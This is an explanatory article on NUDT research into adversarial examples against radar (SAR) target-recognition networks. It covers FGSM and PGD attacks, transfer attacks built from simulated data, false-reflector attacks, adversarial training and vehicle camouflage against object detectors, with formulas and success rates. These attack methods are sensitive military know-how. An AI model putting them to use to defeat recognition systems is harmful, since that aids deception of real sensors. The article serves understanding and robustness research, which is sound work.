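# Research on adversarial examples and AI robustness at China's National University of Defense Technology

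## What is NUDT, and what problem are its researchers studying?

The National University of Defense Technology (NUDT) is a Chinese military university in Changsha, the capital of Hunan province. Some of its researchers study adversarial examples, which are inputs altered, usually slightly, to make a machine-learning model give a wrong answer. Much of this work concerns software that sorts radar images of military vehicles by type, and the changes that make it label one vehicle as another.

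### A university of the armed forces

The National University of Defense Technology (NUDT) answers to the Central Military Commission, which commands China's armed forces. According to the university's *About* page, it began in 1953 in Harbin as an engineering academy of the People's Liberation Army (PLA), moved to Changsha in 1970 and took its present name in 1978. In 2017 the military merged it with several other PLA schools, including institutes for communications, electronic engineering and meteorology.

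The National University of Defense Technology's *At A Glance* page, from about 2024, gives a total of 14 colleges and institutes and counts the TianHe supercomputers and the BeiDou satellite positioning system among the university's achievements. The total is probably out of date, because Jiang (2025) reported in *New academies to boost military training* that the Central Military Commission was setting up an engineering university for the PLA's Information Support Force, partly from NUDT's College of Information and Communication.

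On 18 February 2015 the US Department of Commerce added NUDT to the Entity List, a list of organisations to which exporters may not send goods covered by US export rules without a licence. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Certain Persons to the Entity List* (2015) said that NUDT had used American processors and circuit boards to build the TianHe-1A and TianHe-2 supercomputers, which US officials believed served "nuclear explosive activities". The bureau said it would review licence applications case by case. By June 2019 it had changed this to a presumption of denial, meaning that applications would normally be refused. Its *Addition of Entities to the Entity List and Revision of an Entry* (2019) also added four addresses and an alias, Hunan Guofang Keji University, which it said NUDT had used to continue buying. "Guofang Keji" is Chinese for "defence science and technology".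 Both notices base the listing on NUDT's supercomputers, not on radar recognition or adversarial examples.

### Which papers are NUDT papers

Work on adversarial examples comes from several parts of the university. *Scattering Model Guided Adversarial Examples for SAR Target Recognition* (Peng, Peng et al., 2022) came from the College of Electronic Science and the College of System Engineering. Four of the five researchers who wrote a review of the field, *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Convolutional Neural Network-based Image Recognition Models* (Sun, Chen et al., 2021), belong to an NUDT state key laboratory that studies how complex electromagnetic environments affect electronic systems. Two of these three units work on electronics, which may be why so much of the research involves radar.

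The safest way to identify NUDT work is to check whether at least one author names NUDT as their institution on the paper. Email addresses and degrees are less reliable. *FCA* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2021), a paper on vehicle camouflage, lists nudt.edu.cn addresses for three of its eight authors, but all three name the Academy of Military Science, a separate military research body, as their institution. One of the researchers behind *ColorFD* (2026), an attack on object detection in remote sensing images, took a master's degree at NUDT in 2012 but is now a professor at Beijing University of Chemical Technology.

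Personal names are even less reliable, because several researchers publish as Li Liu. The Li Liu who worked with Peng and colleagues belongs to the College of System Engineering, but a search on the name alone would also return other people's papers. The affiliation test, however, leaves out people with close ties to NUDT who now work elsewhere, and it includes papers with only one NUDT author among many.

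### What an adversarial example is

Yuan, He and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Examples*, a survey from the University of Florida, describe adversarial examples as inputs whose alteration people cannot perceive but which easily fool deep neural networks. (A deep neural network is a program with many layers of adjustable numbers, called weights, which training sets by trial and correction.)

The formal version is short. Let x be an image, y its correct label and f the classifier. The attacker looks for a perturbation δ, meaning a list of changes to the pixels, such that

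f(x + δ) ≠ y and ‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε.

The first condition requires a wrong answer. The second keeps the change small. The norm ‖δ‖ₚ measures the size of the change, and the perturbation budget ε is the largest size the attacker is allowed. Three norms are common, and a change that is small under one can be large under another. The table compares two changes to a grey image of 88 by 88 pixels (7,744 in all), with brightness running from 0 (black) to 1 (white). One turns a single pixel from black to white. The other shifts every pixel by 4/255, which is four of the 255 steps between black and white in an ordinary image file.

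| Norm | What it measures | One pixel, black to white | Every pixel, by 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| l0 | how many pixels change | 1 | 7,744 |
| l2 | square root of the sum of the squared changes | 1 | 1.38 |
| l∞ | the largest change to any one pixel | 1 | 0.016 |

The single white pixel is by far the smaller change under the l0 norm, but more than sixty times larger under the l∞ norm. A result at one budget therefore means little unless the reader knows which norm was used. According to Peng and colleagues, researchers usually choose l0 for changes to few pixels, l2 for stealth and l∞ for efficient computation. The definition doesn't include human eyesight, so a small ε is only a proxy for a change that a person would not notice, and it may be a poor one.

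It is not obvious why such tiny changes should matter at all. The simplest classifier shows how they can. Suppose a linear classifier multiplies each of the 7,744 pixels by a weight and adds up the results to get a score. A positive score means "tank" and a negative one means "truck". Suppose too that the weights have an average size of 0.02, some positive and some negative. An attacker with an l∞ budget of 4/255 lowers every pixel that has a positive weight by the full 4/255 and raises every pixel that has a negative weight by the same amount. Each pixel now pulls the score down by a minute quantity, about 0.0003 on average. But all of them pull the same way, and the total is

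7,744 × 0.02 × 4/255 ≈ 2.4.

If the classifier turns scores into probabilities with the standard logistic formula, a score of 2 means 88% confidence in "tank". After the attack, the picture looks the same, but the score is about −0.4 and the confidence has dropped to 39%, so the answer flips to "truck".

Random noise of the same strength barely changes the score. If every weight has size 0.02 and each pixel is equally likely to move up or down by 4/255, the effects mostly cancel and the typical shift in the score is about 0.03. The attack shifts the score 88 times as much. That factor is the square root of the number of pixels, so the attack's advantage over noise grows with the size of the image. This is why a model can withstand considerable random noise and still fail against a weaker change chosen deliberately.

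Deep networks are not linear, and researchers still disagree about how far this explanation applies to them. Peng and colleagues list it as one hypothesis among several. Other hypotheses are that adversarial examples lie in rare pockets of the space of possible images, which training data almost never reach, or that they arise because the decision boundary tilts too close to the data.

### How an attacker finds one

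For a linear classifier, the attacker can tell from the weights which way to push each pixel. For a deep network, the attacker uses the gradient instead. The loss L is a number that measures how wrong the model's answer is, and its gradient with respect to the image, ∇ₓL, gives the direction to change each pixel to increase the loss fastest. The attacker keeps the weights fixed and changes the image to raise the loss, using the same mathematics that training uses to lower the loss by adjusting the weights.

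The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) does this in one step:

x_adv = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, y)).

Every pixel changes by exactly ε, up or down according to the sign of its gradient. This is the best possible attack within the budget against the linear classifier above. It is cruder against a deep network, because the gradient describes the model only near the starting image and can point in a different direction after a full step of ε.

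Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps, each of size α, and works out the gradient afresh every time:

xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(xₜ, y))).

The symbol Π is the projection. If a step moves a pixel more than ε from its original value, the projection returns it to that limit. PGD takes more computing time than FGSM because it needs one gradient per step, but it usually finds adversarial examples that FGSM misses.

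Both methods are white-box attacks because the attacker must know the model's structure and weights to compute the gradient. A black-box attacker lacks this knowledge and has two main options. One is to send the model many images and infer from its outputs which changes help. The other is to train a surrogate model, attack it with FGSM or PGD, and hope that the resulting images also fool the target. Transferability is how often they do.

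Papers usually report a fooling rate, the share of attacked images that the model misclassifies. The quantity that matters to a defender is worst-case accuracy, which Sun and colleagues define as the probability that the model still answers correctly under the most damaging perturbation within the budget:

ρ(ε) = P[f(x + δ*) = y],

where δ* is the perturbation, of size at most ε, that raises the loss the most. Nobody can compute δ* exactly for a large network, so in practice researchers run an attack such as PGD and count the correct answers that remain. Suppose a model gets 90 of 100 clean images right and PGD breaks 60 of those. The measured figure is 30%, but a better attack might break 20 more, and the true worst-case accuracy would then be 10% or less. Measurements of this kind err in one direction only. They can make a model look safer than it is, never less safe, and a defence that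 happens to resist one weak attack can look excellent.

### Radar images and MSTAR

The radar software performs automatic target recognition (ATR), the classification of vehicles, ships or aircraft in sensor data. Its images come from synthetic aperture radar (SAR). Deep networks have become the standard method for this task, according to *SRAW-Attack* (Zhang, Qin and colleagues, 2026). Zhang, Qin and colleagues work at Fudan University in Shanghai and study the same kind of attack, so the subject is not unique to the military university.

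A SAR sensor is a radar on an aircraft or satellite. An ordinary radar would need an impractically long antenna to capture fine detail along its direction of flight. SAR sends out pulses from successive positions and combines the echoes by computer, as though one antenna stretched along that part of the flight path.

The delay of each echo gives the distance to whatever returned it. A pulse with a wider band of frequencies, B, lets the radar separate smaller differences in distance, down to c/2B, where c is the speed of light. A band of 500 megahertz gives about 30 centimetres. The computer works out position along the flight path from how the echo's phase shifts as the viewing angle changes. At a wavelength of three centimetres, resolving 30 centimetres in this direction requires a sweep of about three degrees. The raw data are samples over frequency and angle, which lie on a fan-shaped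 grid. As Peng and colleagues describe, software resamples them onto a rectangular grid before it forms the image. The standard last step is an inverse Fourier transform, which turns the pattern of waves into a map of positions.

The result looks little like a photograph. Brightness depends on how strongly a structure reflects radio waves back to the radar, so a smooth flat roof can appear black because it reflects the pulse away. At these frequencies, a vehicle's echo is close to the sum of the echoes from separate structures on it, called scatterers. A corner where three metal plates meet shows up as a bright point, and a long cylinder or edge shows up as a line. If the vehicle turns by a few degrees, some of these features fade and others appear. Grainy interference called speckle covers the whole scene. All this makes SAR images hard for people to read. Sun and colleagues argue that an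 attacker can therefore change more in them before anyone notices.

The physics also limits what an attacker can do. In a digital attack, someone with access to the image file can edit any pixel independently of its neighbours. An attacker who can reach only the vehicle or its surroundings has to mount a physical attack, changing the object or scene so that the victim's sensor captures the deception. No real object brightens only one pixel, because the radar spreads each scatterer's response over the surrounding pixels. Peng and colleagues therefore criticise earlier studies for applying attacks designed for photographs directly to SAR images. Random noise or routine filtering can also disrupt very small perturbations.

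Both NUDT groups, like many others in the field, test their attacks on MSTAR (Moving and Stationary Target Acquisition and Recognition), a set of SAR images whose collection US defence agencies funded in the 1990s. The standard version covers ten types of ground vehicle, including a bulldozer and a truck. Most are Soviet designs, such as the T-72 tank and the BMP-2 infantry fighting vehicle. It has 2,747 training images, taken with the radar looking down at 17 degrees, and 2,425 test images, taken at 15 degrees.

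That split makes the test easy. The training and test images differ by only two degrees in viewing angle and show much the same vehicles on similar ground. Good networks classify nearly all the clean images correctly, so almost every error under attack is due to the attack, which makes its effect easy to measure. The test is less useful for judging how a system would perform in the field, with unfamiliar terrain or equipment strapped to the hull. Peng and colleagues also note that on MSTAR, different attacks on different models tend to push images into the same few wrong classes, which hints that some of the weakness comes from the dataset.

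## How easily can image recognition be fooled, and how much must the attacker know?

The 2021 review by Sun and colleagues begins by noting that satellites and drones collect images faster than experts can read them, so neural networks already do part of the offline work of producing intelligence. They expect many more networks to run on computers close to the sensor, because data links are slow and an enemy may jam them. These networks would pick out targets and select which images deserve attention.

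That makes the network itself worth attacking. They argue that a pattern designed for the outside of a target can hide it from recognition software more cheaply and flexibly than traditional electromagnetic stealth. They give no cost figures, and every attack in their experiments alters image files rather than vehicles.

### Where an attacker can strike

Sun and colleagues divide the development of a recognition system into five stages, each with its own weak points.

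| Stage | What the developers do | Examples of attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Task planning | define the problem, choose a model and software | backdoors in the software, a poisoned ready-made model |
| Data collection | gather and label images | false images or labels |
| Training | set the network's weights | tampering through a cloud service, hidden triggers |
| Inference | run the trained network on new images | evasion, reverse engineering |
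| Deployment | install the system on working hardware | hardware flaws, backdoors in the operating system |

They consider inference the most exposed stage because many attacks there require no knowledge of the model or its training data. Adversarial examples are used at this stage. Poisoning corrupts the training images so that the network learns the wrong boundary between classes, but an enemy can rarely access those images.

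The review traces the weakness to three properties of deep networks. First, they learn correlations and cannot tell accidental ones from causes. This problem is worst where training images are scarce, as they often are in security work. Second, they accept a vast range of inputs. VGG-16, a common network, takes colour images of 224 by 224 pixels. There are 2 to the power of 1,204,224 such images, and training covers almost none of them. Third, nobody can read from the weights what a network has learned, so a defender notices an attack only through the wrong answers.

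The size of the input space does not fully explain why networks misclassify images so close to ordinary pictures. Nearly all possible images are meaningless static, and mistakes on them would harm nobody. Sun and colleagues suggest that a network's boundary between two classes never quite matches the true one. They add that an attacker can easily find where the two differ when an image has thousands of dimensions, but they too treat the cause as an open question.

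### Ships and single pixels

The review's main test used 420 radar images of ships: 122 container ships, 158 cargo ships, 94 fishing boats and 46 tankers. Sun and colleagues trained a ResNet-101 network on four fifths of each class and attacked it on the rest. They chose this network because it had resisted attacks comparatively well on the same images.

FGSM and PGD could change each pixel's brightness by up to 16 steps out of 255. DeepFool and C&W (named after Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner) search for the smallest change that produces a wrong answer. HopSkipJump and the one-pixel attack use the network's outputs and don't need its weights. In the table, a structural similarity of 1 means the altered image matches the original. Noise tolerance estimates how much further disturbance an altered image can undergo before it stops fooling the network.

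| Attack | Accuracy left (%) | Structural similarity | Noise tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 62.79 | 0.08 | 0.39 |
| PGD | 29.07 | 0.23 | 0.47 |
| DeepFool | 29.07 | 0.90 | 0.25 |
| C&W | 40.70 | 0.96 | 0.12 |
| HopSkipJump | 62.79 | 0.68 | 0.06 |
| One pixel | 79.82 | 0.90 | 0.14 |

The test set is too small to justify reporting results to two decimal places. A fifth of each class, rounded up, makes 86 test images, and the figures for FGSM, PGD and C&W correspond exactly to 54, 25 and 35 correct answers out of 86. Each ship image therefore changes the result by 1.2 percentage points. The 95% confidence intervals run from about 52% to 72% for FGSM, from 21% to 39% for PGD and from 31% to 51% for C&W. These results are enough to show that PGD does far more damage than FGSM, but the ten-image difference between PGD and C&W is hardly enough to rank PGD higher. The one-pixel figure does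 not correspond to a whole number of images out of 86, so it may be a misprint.

*The Research for the Robustness of SAR Ship Identification CNN* (Xu, Sun and colleagues, 2020) describes networks as highly accurate on ships but finds that small changes easily fool most of them. Its table has no row for unaltered images, but accuracy after the one-pixel attack was about 80%. Because an attack of this kind only turns correct answers into wrong ones, accuracy before it was probably at least that high. On that estimate, FGSM lowered accuracy by at least 17 points and PGD by at least 50.

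With a structural similarity of 0.08, the changes were hardly invisible. Much of a ship picture is dark sea, where a shift of 16 steps probably shows up as texture. C&W left the picture almost intact, but its images tolerated only about a quarter as much extra noise as PGD's. An image that barely crosses the boundary between two classes is easy to push back over it, so an attacker has to trade concealment against resistance to noise.

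HopSkipJump lowered accuracy to the same level as FGSM did, but without using the model's weights. Keeping the weights secret is therefore weak protection if outsiders can submit images and see the model's answers.

Sun and colleagues then tested whether one change could work against two sensors. Military reconnaissance often uses both cameras and radar, and an attack designed for cameras may be obvious on radar. They took matched optical and radar images of five kinds of terrain (housing, industry, forest, sand and water) and trained a separate network for each sensor. A search then chose one pixel position for both images, with a different brightness in each, by starting from 100 random candidates and running 100 rounds of trial and selection. Accuracy fell from 92.36% to 30.98% on the optical images and from 81.24% to 42.07% on the radar images.

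The test set held 6,636 scenes, so sampling error is small. The images were only 32 by 32 pixels, so one pixel is about a thousandth of the picture, compared with a fifty-thousandth in the ship test. This may be why changing a single pixel did so much more harm. The review doesn't report how often both networks failed on the same scene, which matters to anyone using one sensor to check the other. The two accuracies imply that this happened on between 27% and 58% of scenes.

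Two smaller experiments examined the networks' internal responses. In one, Sun and colleagues made VGG-16 label a BTR-70 armoured personnel carrier as a ZIL-131 truck. When they used the PGD attack, the network's responses resembled those for a truck from the second layer of filters. With DeepFool and C&W, the resemblance appeared only at the thirteenth and last layer. The other experiment tested a remedy in which a network was trained first on 400 unlabelled images per class and then on 200 labelled ones. Its responses centred more on the main object in the picture than those of a network trained on 600 labelled images. This evidence is only suggestive, because it consists of heat maps and doesn't include accuracy under attack.

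### When the attacker cannot reach the model

Most research in this field has studied attacks that assume full knowledge of the model. *Intelligent Radar Image Recognition Countermeasures* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), a review with an NUDT contact address, lists 14 studies of attacks on two-dimensional radar images. Nine cover only these "white-box" attacks, three cover only "black-box" attacks, which don't require full knowledge, and two cover both.

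One of the black-box methods is the speckle-variant attack, which Peng Bowen and others published in 2022. It manipulates the speckle in a radar image while searching for a perturbation, with the aim of finding one that also works on other models. The reasoning is presumably that a perturbation that depends on one pattern of speckle will fail on another model. Gao and colleagues credit the attack with confining the changes to part of the image, but object that it does not connect the altered pixels to any radar signal.

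Even black-box attacks of this sort usually assume that the attacker has the victim model's training data, because researchers train the surrogate on the same images, typically the MSTAR training set. Peng, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Assessing the Synthetic-to-Measured Adversarial Vulnerability of SAR ATR*, call this the measured-to-measured setting and consider its results "insignificant or misleading" when the owner protects both the model and its data. A military recognition system does not answer queries over the internet, and its owner does not publish the radar images used to train it.

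Their alternative is the synthetic-to-measured setting. Suppose an army wants to protect its tanks from an enemy's radar. It has none of the enemy's images, but it knows the exact shape of its own vehicles and can simulate how they would look. It can work out the radar's frequency, resolution and viewing angle from intelligence and intercepted signals. The attacker trains a surrogate f_s on simulated images alone and uses it to compute a perturbation δ for a simulated image x_syn, within the usual budget. The attack succeeds if the same δ, added to the real radar image x_real of that vehicle, fools the victim f_v:

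f_v(x_real + δ) ≠ y.

The experiments used SAMPLE, a dataset from the US Air Force Research Laboratory that pairs 1,345 real radar images with simulations of the same scenes. It covers ten vehicles, including the American M1 and Soviet T-72 tanks. A ResNet-18 surrogate classified over 99.9% of the simulated images correctly, but only 66.47% of the real ones.

Attacks were also less effective when the surrogate had trained only on simulated images. With a perturbation budget of 16/255, the best methods then fooled eleven victim networks about 40% of the time, compared with about 80% when the surrogate had trained on real images. Even the lower rate is far above that of random noise within the same budget, which fooled the victims in less than 0.2% of cases on average.

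### Improving a surrogate blind

The transferability estimation attack (TEA) tries to win back the lost ground without any access to the victim. A transferred perturbation works when the surrogate's gradient points roughly the same way as the victim's. The attacker would like to adjust the surrogate until the two agree, but cannot compute the victim's gradient. Peng and colleagues therefore maximise a stand-in. Let g be the gradient of the original surrogate, g* that of the improved one, and n random noise. The cosine of two gradients is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are unrelated. The stand-in is the average of two such cosines:

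L_data = cos(g*(x_syn + n), g*(x_syn))

L_model = cos(g*(x_syn), g(x_syn))

L_total = ½ (L_data + L_model).

L_data is high if adding noise to an image barely changes the direction of the gradient. The noisy copy substitutes for the real image, which the attacker doesn't have, on the assumption that a direction that changes little under noise will also change little between simulation and reality. L_model keeps the improved surrogate close to the original surrogate, whose gradients already agree slightly with those of the victim models on most images.

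The attacker first retrains the surrogate for 20 rounds, rewarding both correct answers and a high L_data. The attacker then keeps the weights fixed and searches for better settings of two features of the network's design. One is the activation function, which sets how much of a signal each unit passes on. A smooth curve replaces its usual sharp corner. The other is a factor that reduces part of what each block of layers contributes. The search tries 50 combinations and keeps the one with the highest L_total.

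Peng and colleagues tested how well L_total tracks actual success against the victim models by comparing the two across 100 random designs. The correlation was 0.85 for the original surrogate and 0.94 after retraining. With PGD, a search on L_data alone brought the success rate to 38.75%, and including L_model raised it to 47.36%.

TEA recovers much more of the loss with some attacks than with others. All figures below are for a ResNet-18 surrogate and are averaged over the victim models. The translation-invariant attack makes perturbations less sensitive to small shifts of the image. The cross-domain and "beyond ImageNet" attacks train a second network to produce perturbations, and the cosine-similarity attack searches for a single perturbation that works on every image.

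| Attack | Real images (%) | Simulations only (%) | Simulations with TEA (%) | Share of the loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 51.87 | 24.97 | 47.36 | 83% |
| Translation-invariant | 78.67 | 42.50 | 56.23 | 38% |
| Cross-domain | 79.53 | 39.50 | 49.28 | 24% |
| Beyond ImageNet | 79.01 | 41.09 | 49.07 | 21% |
| Cosine-similarity | 47.99 | 25.69 | 34.03 | 37% |

PGD with TEA comes close to its result with real images, as Peng and colleagues stress, but PGD was a weak attack to begin with. For the three strongest methods in the table, TEA recovers between a fifth and two fifths of the success lost without real images, and an attacker with real data still leads by more than 20 points. Success also varies with the target network. PGD with TEA fooled one network on 29% of images and another on 68%, and the attacker would not know in advance which kind the enemy had.

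Surprisingly, the surrogates that recognised real vehicles more accurately produced less successful attacks, so an attacker who chose a surrogate by its accuracy would have picked the wrong one. Adding noise to the training images raised the surrogate's accuracy on real images from 66.47% to 90.91% but lowered its attack success rate from 24.97% to 17.56%. The full TEA treatment reduced accuracy to 46.82% and raised the success rate to 45.22%.

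### What the simulated attacker still knows

This setting is stricter than earlier ones, but the attacker still knows a lot. Each perturbation is computed from a simulation of the same vehicle at the same angle as in the real image, and is aligned with that image pixel for pixel. If a tank turned after the perturbation was computed but before the radar passed, the attacker would need a new one. The cosine-similarity attack avoids this problem by using one perturbation for every image, but it succeeds only a third of the time, even with TEA. Peng and colleagues say that mismatches in viewing geometry, radar settings, imaging software and vehicle types should be tested next.

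The researchers also tested less ideal conditions. Adding speckle to the simulated images or blurring them made little difference. Transfer got worse when they trained the surrogate and victim models on separate random selections of 70% of the data, though TEA still helped. Combining TEA with adversarial scatterers, artificial bright structures that imitate real reflectors, raised average success from 26.25% to 35.25% on 100 images.

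Because the dataset is small, the victim models trained on all 1,345 real images, and the attacks used those same images. The models' near-perfect accuracy therefore partly reflects memorization, and the attacks' success rates may not carry over to new images. Peng and colleagues present the setting as a tool for defenders, who can simulate a strong attacker because they know their own vehicles, radar and software.

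Jin, Zhou and colleagues (2025) have since studied the synthetic-to-measured setting, which they call extreme because the attacker knows so little. *Optimal adversarial sample generation method in SAR ATR* (Su, Quan and colleagues, 2026), whose corresponding author has an NUDT email address, uses an easier setting. It splits MSTAR between the attacker and the victim, so that each has about 2,780 images and they share none. This is a fairer test than training both on the same images, but the attacker still has real images of the same ten vehicle types, taken with the same kind of radar as the victim's.

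Under those conditions, combining several surrogates and applying a series of transformations to the images cut the victims' average accuracy to 8.96%. Su and colleagues then tested how strong the perturbation could be before YOLOv10, a network that finds objects in images, detected it. At the strongest setting that escaped detection, accuracy was 28.81%, about 20 points higher than when the attack did not have to stay hidden. Faster R-CNN, an older detector, was easier to evade, so the perturbation could be stronger and accuracy was only 12.37%.

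Zhang and colleagues at Fudan University used a different method to make their attack hard to notice. Instead of adding noise, it bends the image slightly by moving nine control points, with more movement allowed in the background than on the vehicle. When the attacker had full knowledge of each model, the attack fooled eight networks 78.62% of the time on average, compared with 72.95% for PGD, and its images were closest to the originals on two of three measures. The attack exploits the fact that networks trained on MSTAR rely partly on the ground around a vehicle, so an attacker can fool them while barely changing the vehicle itself.

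## Can a real object fool the sensor, and can training prevent it?

An attacker who can reach the vehicle but not the image file has to deceive the radar with real objects. In 2022, Peng and colleagues at NUDT proposed an attack for this situation, the Scattering Model Guided Adversarial Attack (SMGAA), which searches for false reflectors instead of altered pixels.

### From pixels to reflectors

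Because a radar spreads every echo over several pixels, no real object can produce the pixel-by-pixel changes of an attack such as PGD. SMGAA therefore allows only changes that a simple reflector could cause. It describes them with the attributed scattering center model, a standard formula from 1999. Without two minor terms, the echo of one reflector at frequency f and viewing angle φ is

E(f, φ) = A · exp[−j(4πf/c)(x cos φ + y sin φ)] · sinc[(2πf/c) L sin(φ − φ₀)].

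Here A is the strength of the echo, c is the speed of light and j is the square root of −1. The reflector's position (x, y) determines how far the wave travels, and so the phase of the echo. L is the reflector's length and φ₀ is the direction it faces. The sinc function equals 1 at zero and falls quickly away from it, so a long reflector is bright only when the radar faces it almost head-on. At a wavelength of three centimetres, the echo of a strip one metre long vanishes when the radar is a little under one degree off head-on. A small corner of three metal plates counts as a point (L = 0) and stays bright over a much wider range of angles.

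One of the two missing terms describes how the echo varies with frequency, and the other describes a slight further variation with angle for point-like reflectors. Peng and colleagues varied both terms, and the fooling rate stayed the same.

Software turns the calculated echo into a small image I(Θ), where Θ stands for the full description of the reflectors, and adds it to the stored picture x. The attacker then looks for the description that makes the classifier's loss as large as possible:

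maximise L(x + I(Θ), y) over Θ.

This is the same idea as PGD with far fewer variables. The full model uses seven numbers per reflector, or 21 for three reflectors, while a pixel attack on an 88 by 88 image can adjust 7,744. Following the gradient alone often gets stuck, so the search starts from many random candidates, varies its step size and sometimes accepts a change that weakens the attack. It also keeps each false reflector no brighter than the brightest point on the vehicle.

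### What a few reflectors do to a classifier

Peng and colleagues tested SMGAA on 1,000 MSTAR images, 100 of each vehicle type, that eight networks had all classified correctly. On average, one false reflector fooled the networks 53.7% of the time, two 77.1% and three 87.2%. With three reflectors, MobileNetV2 was the hardest to fool, at 74.8%, and AlexNet the easiest, at 93.0%.

These are white-box results. When the attacker computed three reflectors on one network and tried them on another, the average success rate fell to 25.7%. The table compares SMGAA with other attacks on the same images. Median filtering, a routine way to clean up a noisy image, replaces each pixel with the middle value of its neighbourhood.

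| Attack | Fooling rate (%) | After median filtering (%) | Transfer to other networks (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SMGAA, three reflectors | 87.2 | 62.7 | 25.7 |
| PGD | 53.8 | 7.6 | 1.3 |
| PGD limited to few pixels | 80.4 | 0.2 | 44.3 |
| C&W | 99.8 | 1.1 | 0.7 |
| Speckle-variant attack | 85.6 | 77.0 | 38.3 |

SMGAA is far harder to filter out than most pixel attacks, as expected for an attack that looks like part of the scene. The speckle-variant attack, an earlier method from the same group, does better in the table on both resistance to filtering and transfer, so the argument for SMGAA is its physical plausibility.

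The comparison also puts PGD at a disadvantage. To match the average change that three reflectors cause, Peng and colleagues let PGD change each pixel by at most about 1.4/255. At that limit, PGD fooled AConvNet, a small network designed for radar images, only 5.3% of the time, compared with 58.1% at 4/255.

The attack's success depends heavily on where the reflector is placed. In a smaller test with one reflector, searches that began on the vehicle or in its radar shadow succeeded 45.6% of the time, compared with 20.9% for searches that began in the background. This result is slightly at odds with the argument of Zhang and colleagues at Fudan University that radar classifiers rely too much on the background. Both could be true, since distorting the whole background is a much larger change than adding one bright point to it.

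### Has anyone put a reflector in front of a radar?

Peng and colleagues computed every result on stored images and left real-world validation to future work, so their experiments do not show whether a real object can fool the sensor. Three years later, Lemeire, Law and colleagues (2025) wrote in *SAIPAS*, a study from Adelaide University, that nobody had physically demonstrated an attack on a SAR system and that all evaluations were still simulations.

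There are reasons to expect a real test to go differently. Peng and colleagues argue that adding the reflector to the finished image is equivalent to adding its echo to the radar signal, because the Fourier transform is linear. That is true of the full signal, which has both strength and phase, but the classifiers use only brightness, which isn't linear. Suppose the vehicle and the reflector return echoes of strength 0.6 and 0.4 to the same pixel. Adding the brightnesses always gives 1.0, but the real combined brightness can be anything from 0.2 to 1.0, depending on how closely the two echoes are in phase. The error matters most for reflectors on the vehicle, where the echoes overlap.

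The viewing angle is a bigger problem. SMGAA computes a new set of reflectors for each image, which assumes the attacker knows exactly where the radar will be. Lemeire and colleagues simulate corner reflectors from many directions and look for one arrangement that works across all of them. With four reflectors and full knowledge of AConvNet, this fooled the network 69.1% of the time. SMGAA fooled the same type of network 91.9% of the time with three reflectors and a known angle. The test conditions differ, so the gap is only a rough guide to how much knowing the angle helps.

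In their 2024 study of attacks built on simulated data, Peng and colleagues mention an alternative to reflectors, which is to reproduce pixel-style noise with devices such as phase-switched screens. These surfaces alter the radar wave as they reflect it. Lemeire and colleagues say the technology is still developing.

### Training on one attack

The 2022 paper presents defence as the most direct use of SMGAA. The method is adversarial training, which in general means solving

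minimise over θ the average of [ maximise over δ in S the loss L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ],

where θ stands for the network's weights and S for the set of changes the attacker may make. The inner step finds the worst change for each training image, and the outer step adjusts the weights to withstand it. Everything depends on S, because the network never meets a change outside that set.

Peng and colleagues trained AConvNet in three ways: normally, on images with three false reflectors, and on images altered by PGD. They used a quick, weak version of the search to generate the reflectors for training and the full version for testing. The table gives accuracy in per cent, with PGD limited to 4/255.

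| Test | Normal training | Trained on reflectors | Trained on PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 98.1 | 97.4 | 96.5 |
| One reflector | 39.6 | 80.8 | 39.3 |
| Two reflectors | 17.6 | 62.5 | 19.3 |
| Three reflectors | 8.1 | 46.3 | 10.9 |
| PGD | 41.9 | 13.4 | 86.5 |

Each kind of training worked against its own attack but not the other, and barely reduced accuracy on clean images. PGD training left the network almost as exposed to reflectors as before, which makes sense because a reflector can change a few pixels by far more than 4/255. Training on reflectors made the network more vulnerable to PGD, and accuracy under that attack fell from 41.9% to 13.4%. This may be because the network learned to rely less on isolated bright points and more on faint texture across the picture, which PGD corrupts. Peng and colleagues don't test this explanation, and they report no network trained on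 both attacks together.

Even the successful defence is partial. With it, the network gets fewer than half the images right under three reflectors, which is much better than 8% but still too low to rely on. The result also comes from only one network, the smallest of the eight.

This affects how much a reader should trust a robustness score. *ARMOR* (2026), a study of efficient radar recognition, defines adversarial robustness as accuracy under PGD, which it describes as a widely used measure. The PGD-trained network scores very well on that measure, yet three reflectors fool it about nine times in ten. *ARMOR* also notes that adversarial training often needs a wider or deeper network, which takes more computing to run, a drawback for equipment on an aircraft or satellite.

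### Learning from unlabelled images

Ordinary adversarial training needs a correct label for every image, and labelled radar images are scarce. Xu and others at NUDT tried adversarial training without labels in *Adversarial Self-Supervised Learning for Robust SAR Target Recognition* (2021). Their attack looks for the small change that moves the network's internal description of an image furthest from its description of another version of the same image. Training then makes the two descriptions more similar. The network uses labels only afterwards, to learn the names of the classes. Xu and colleagues reported accuracy under attack that was competitive with training on labelled adversarial examples. The method still has to assume some set S of allowed changes, so the lesson from the reflector experiment also applies.

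NUDT researchers have since used unlabelled images on a larger scale, to improve accuracy rather than robustness. *SARATR-X* (2024) describes a foundation model for radar, a general network that others can adapt to their own tasks. It learns by filling in hidden parts of radar images, and it beat earlier models by several percentage points on a number of recognition and detection tests. It seems that no one has published a test of it against adversarial examples. This gap is significant because an attacker with a copy of a shared foundation model could use it as a good surrogate for every system built on it. *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2025), a review of the field, lists stable performance under adversarial perturbations and jamming among the requirements for such systems.

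### Camouflage for cameras

Physical attacks on cameras are much easier to try, since a printer or a screen can produce the pattern. *FCA*, the vehicle camouflage from Zhejiang University and the Academy of Military Science, takes a similar approach to SMGAA. Wang and colleagues optimise the paint on a three-dimensional model of a car, covering everything but the glass, tyres and lights. A renderer draws the painted car from many angles and distances, and software pastes it into scenes from CARLA, a driving simulator. The optimisation lowers three outputs of the detector YOLO-V3: the overlap between its predicted box and the car, its confidence that the box holds any object, and the probability it gives to "car". Another term in the objective keeps neighbouring colours similar, so the pattern looks less like static.

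Wang and colleagues then tested the paint on four detectors they had not used in the search. YOLO-V5's rate of correct detections fell from 92.07% to 32.07%, and the rates of the other three fell by 52 to 59 percentage points. A full-coverage version of an earlier camouflage reduced YOLO-V5's rate only to 60.52%, so covering the whole car explains only part of the effect.

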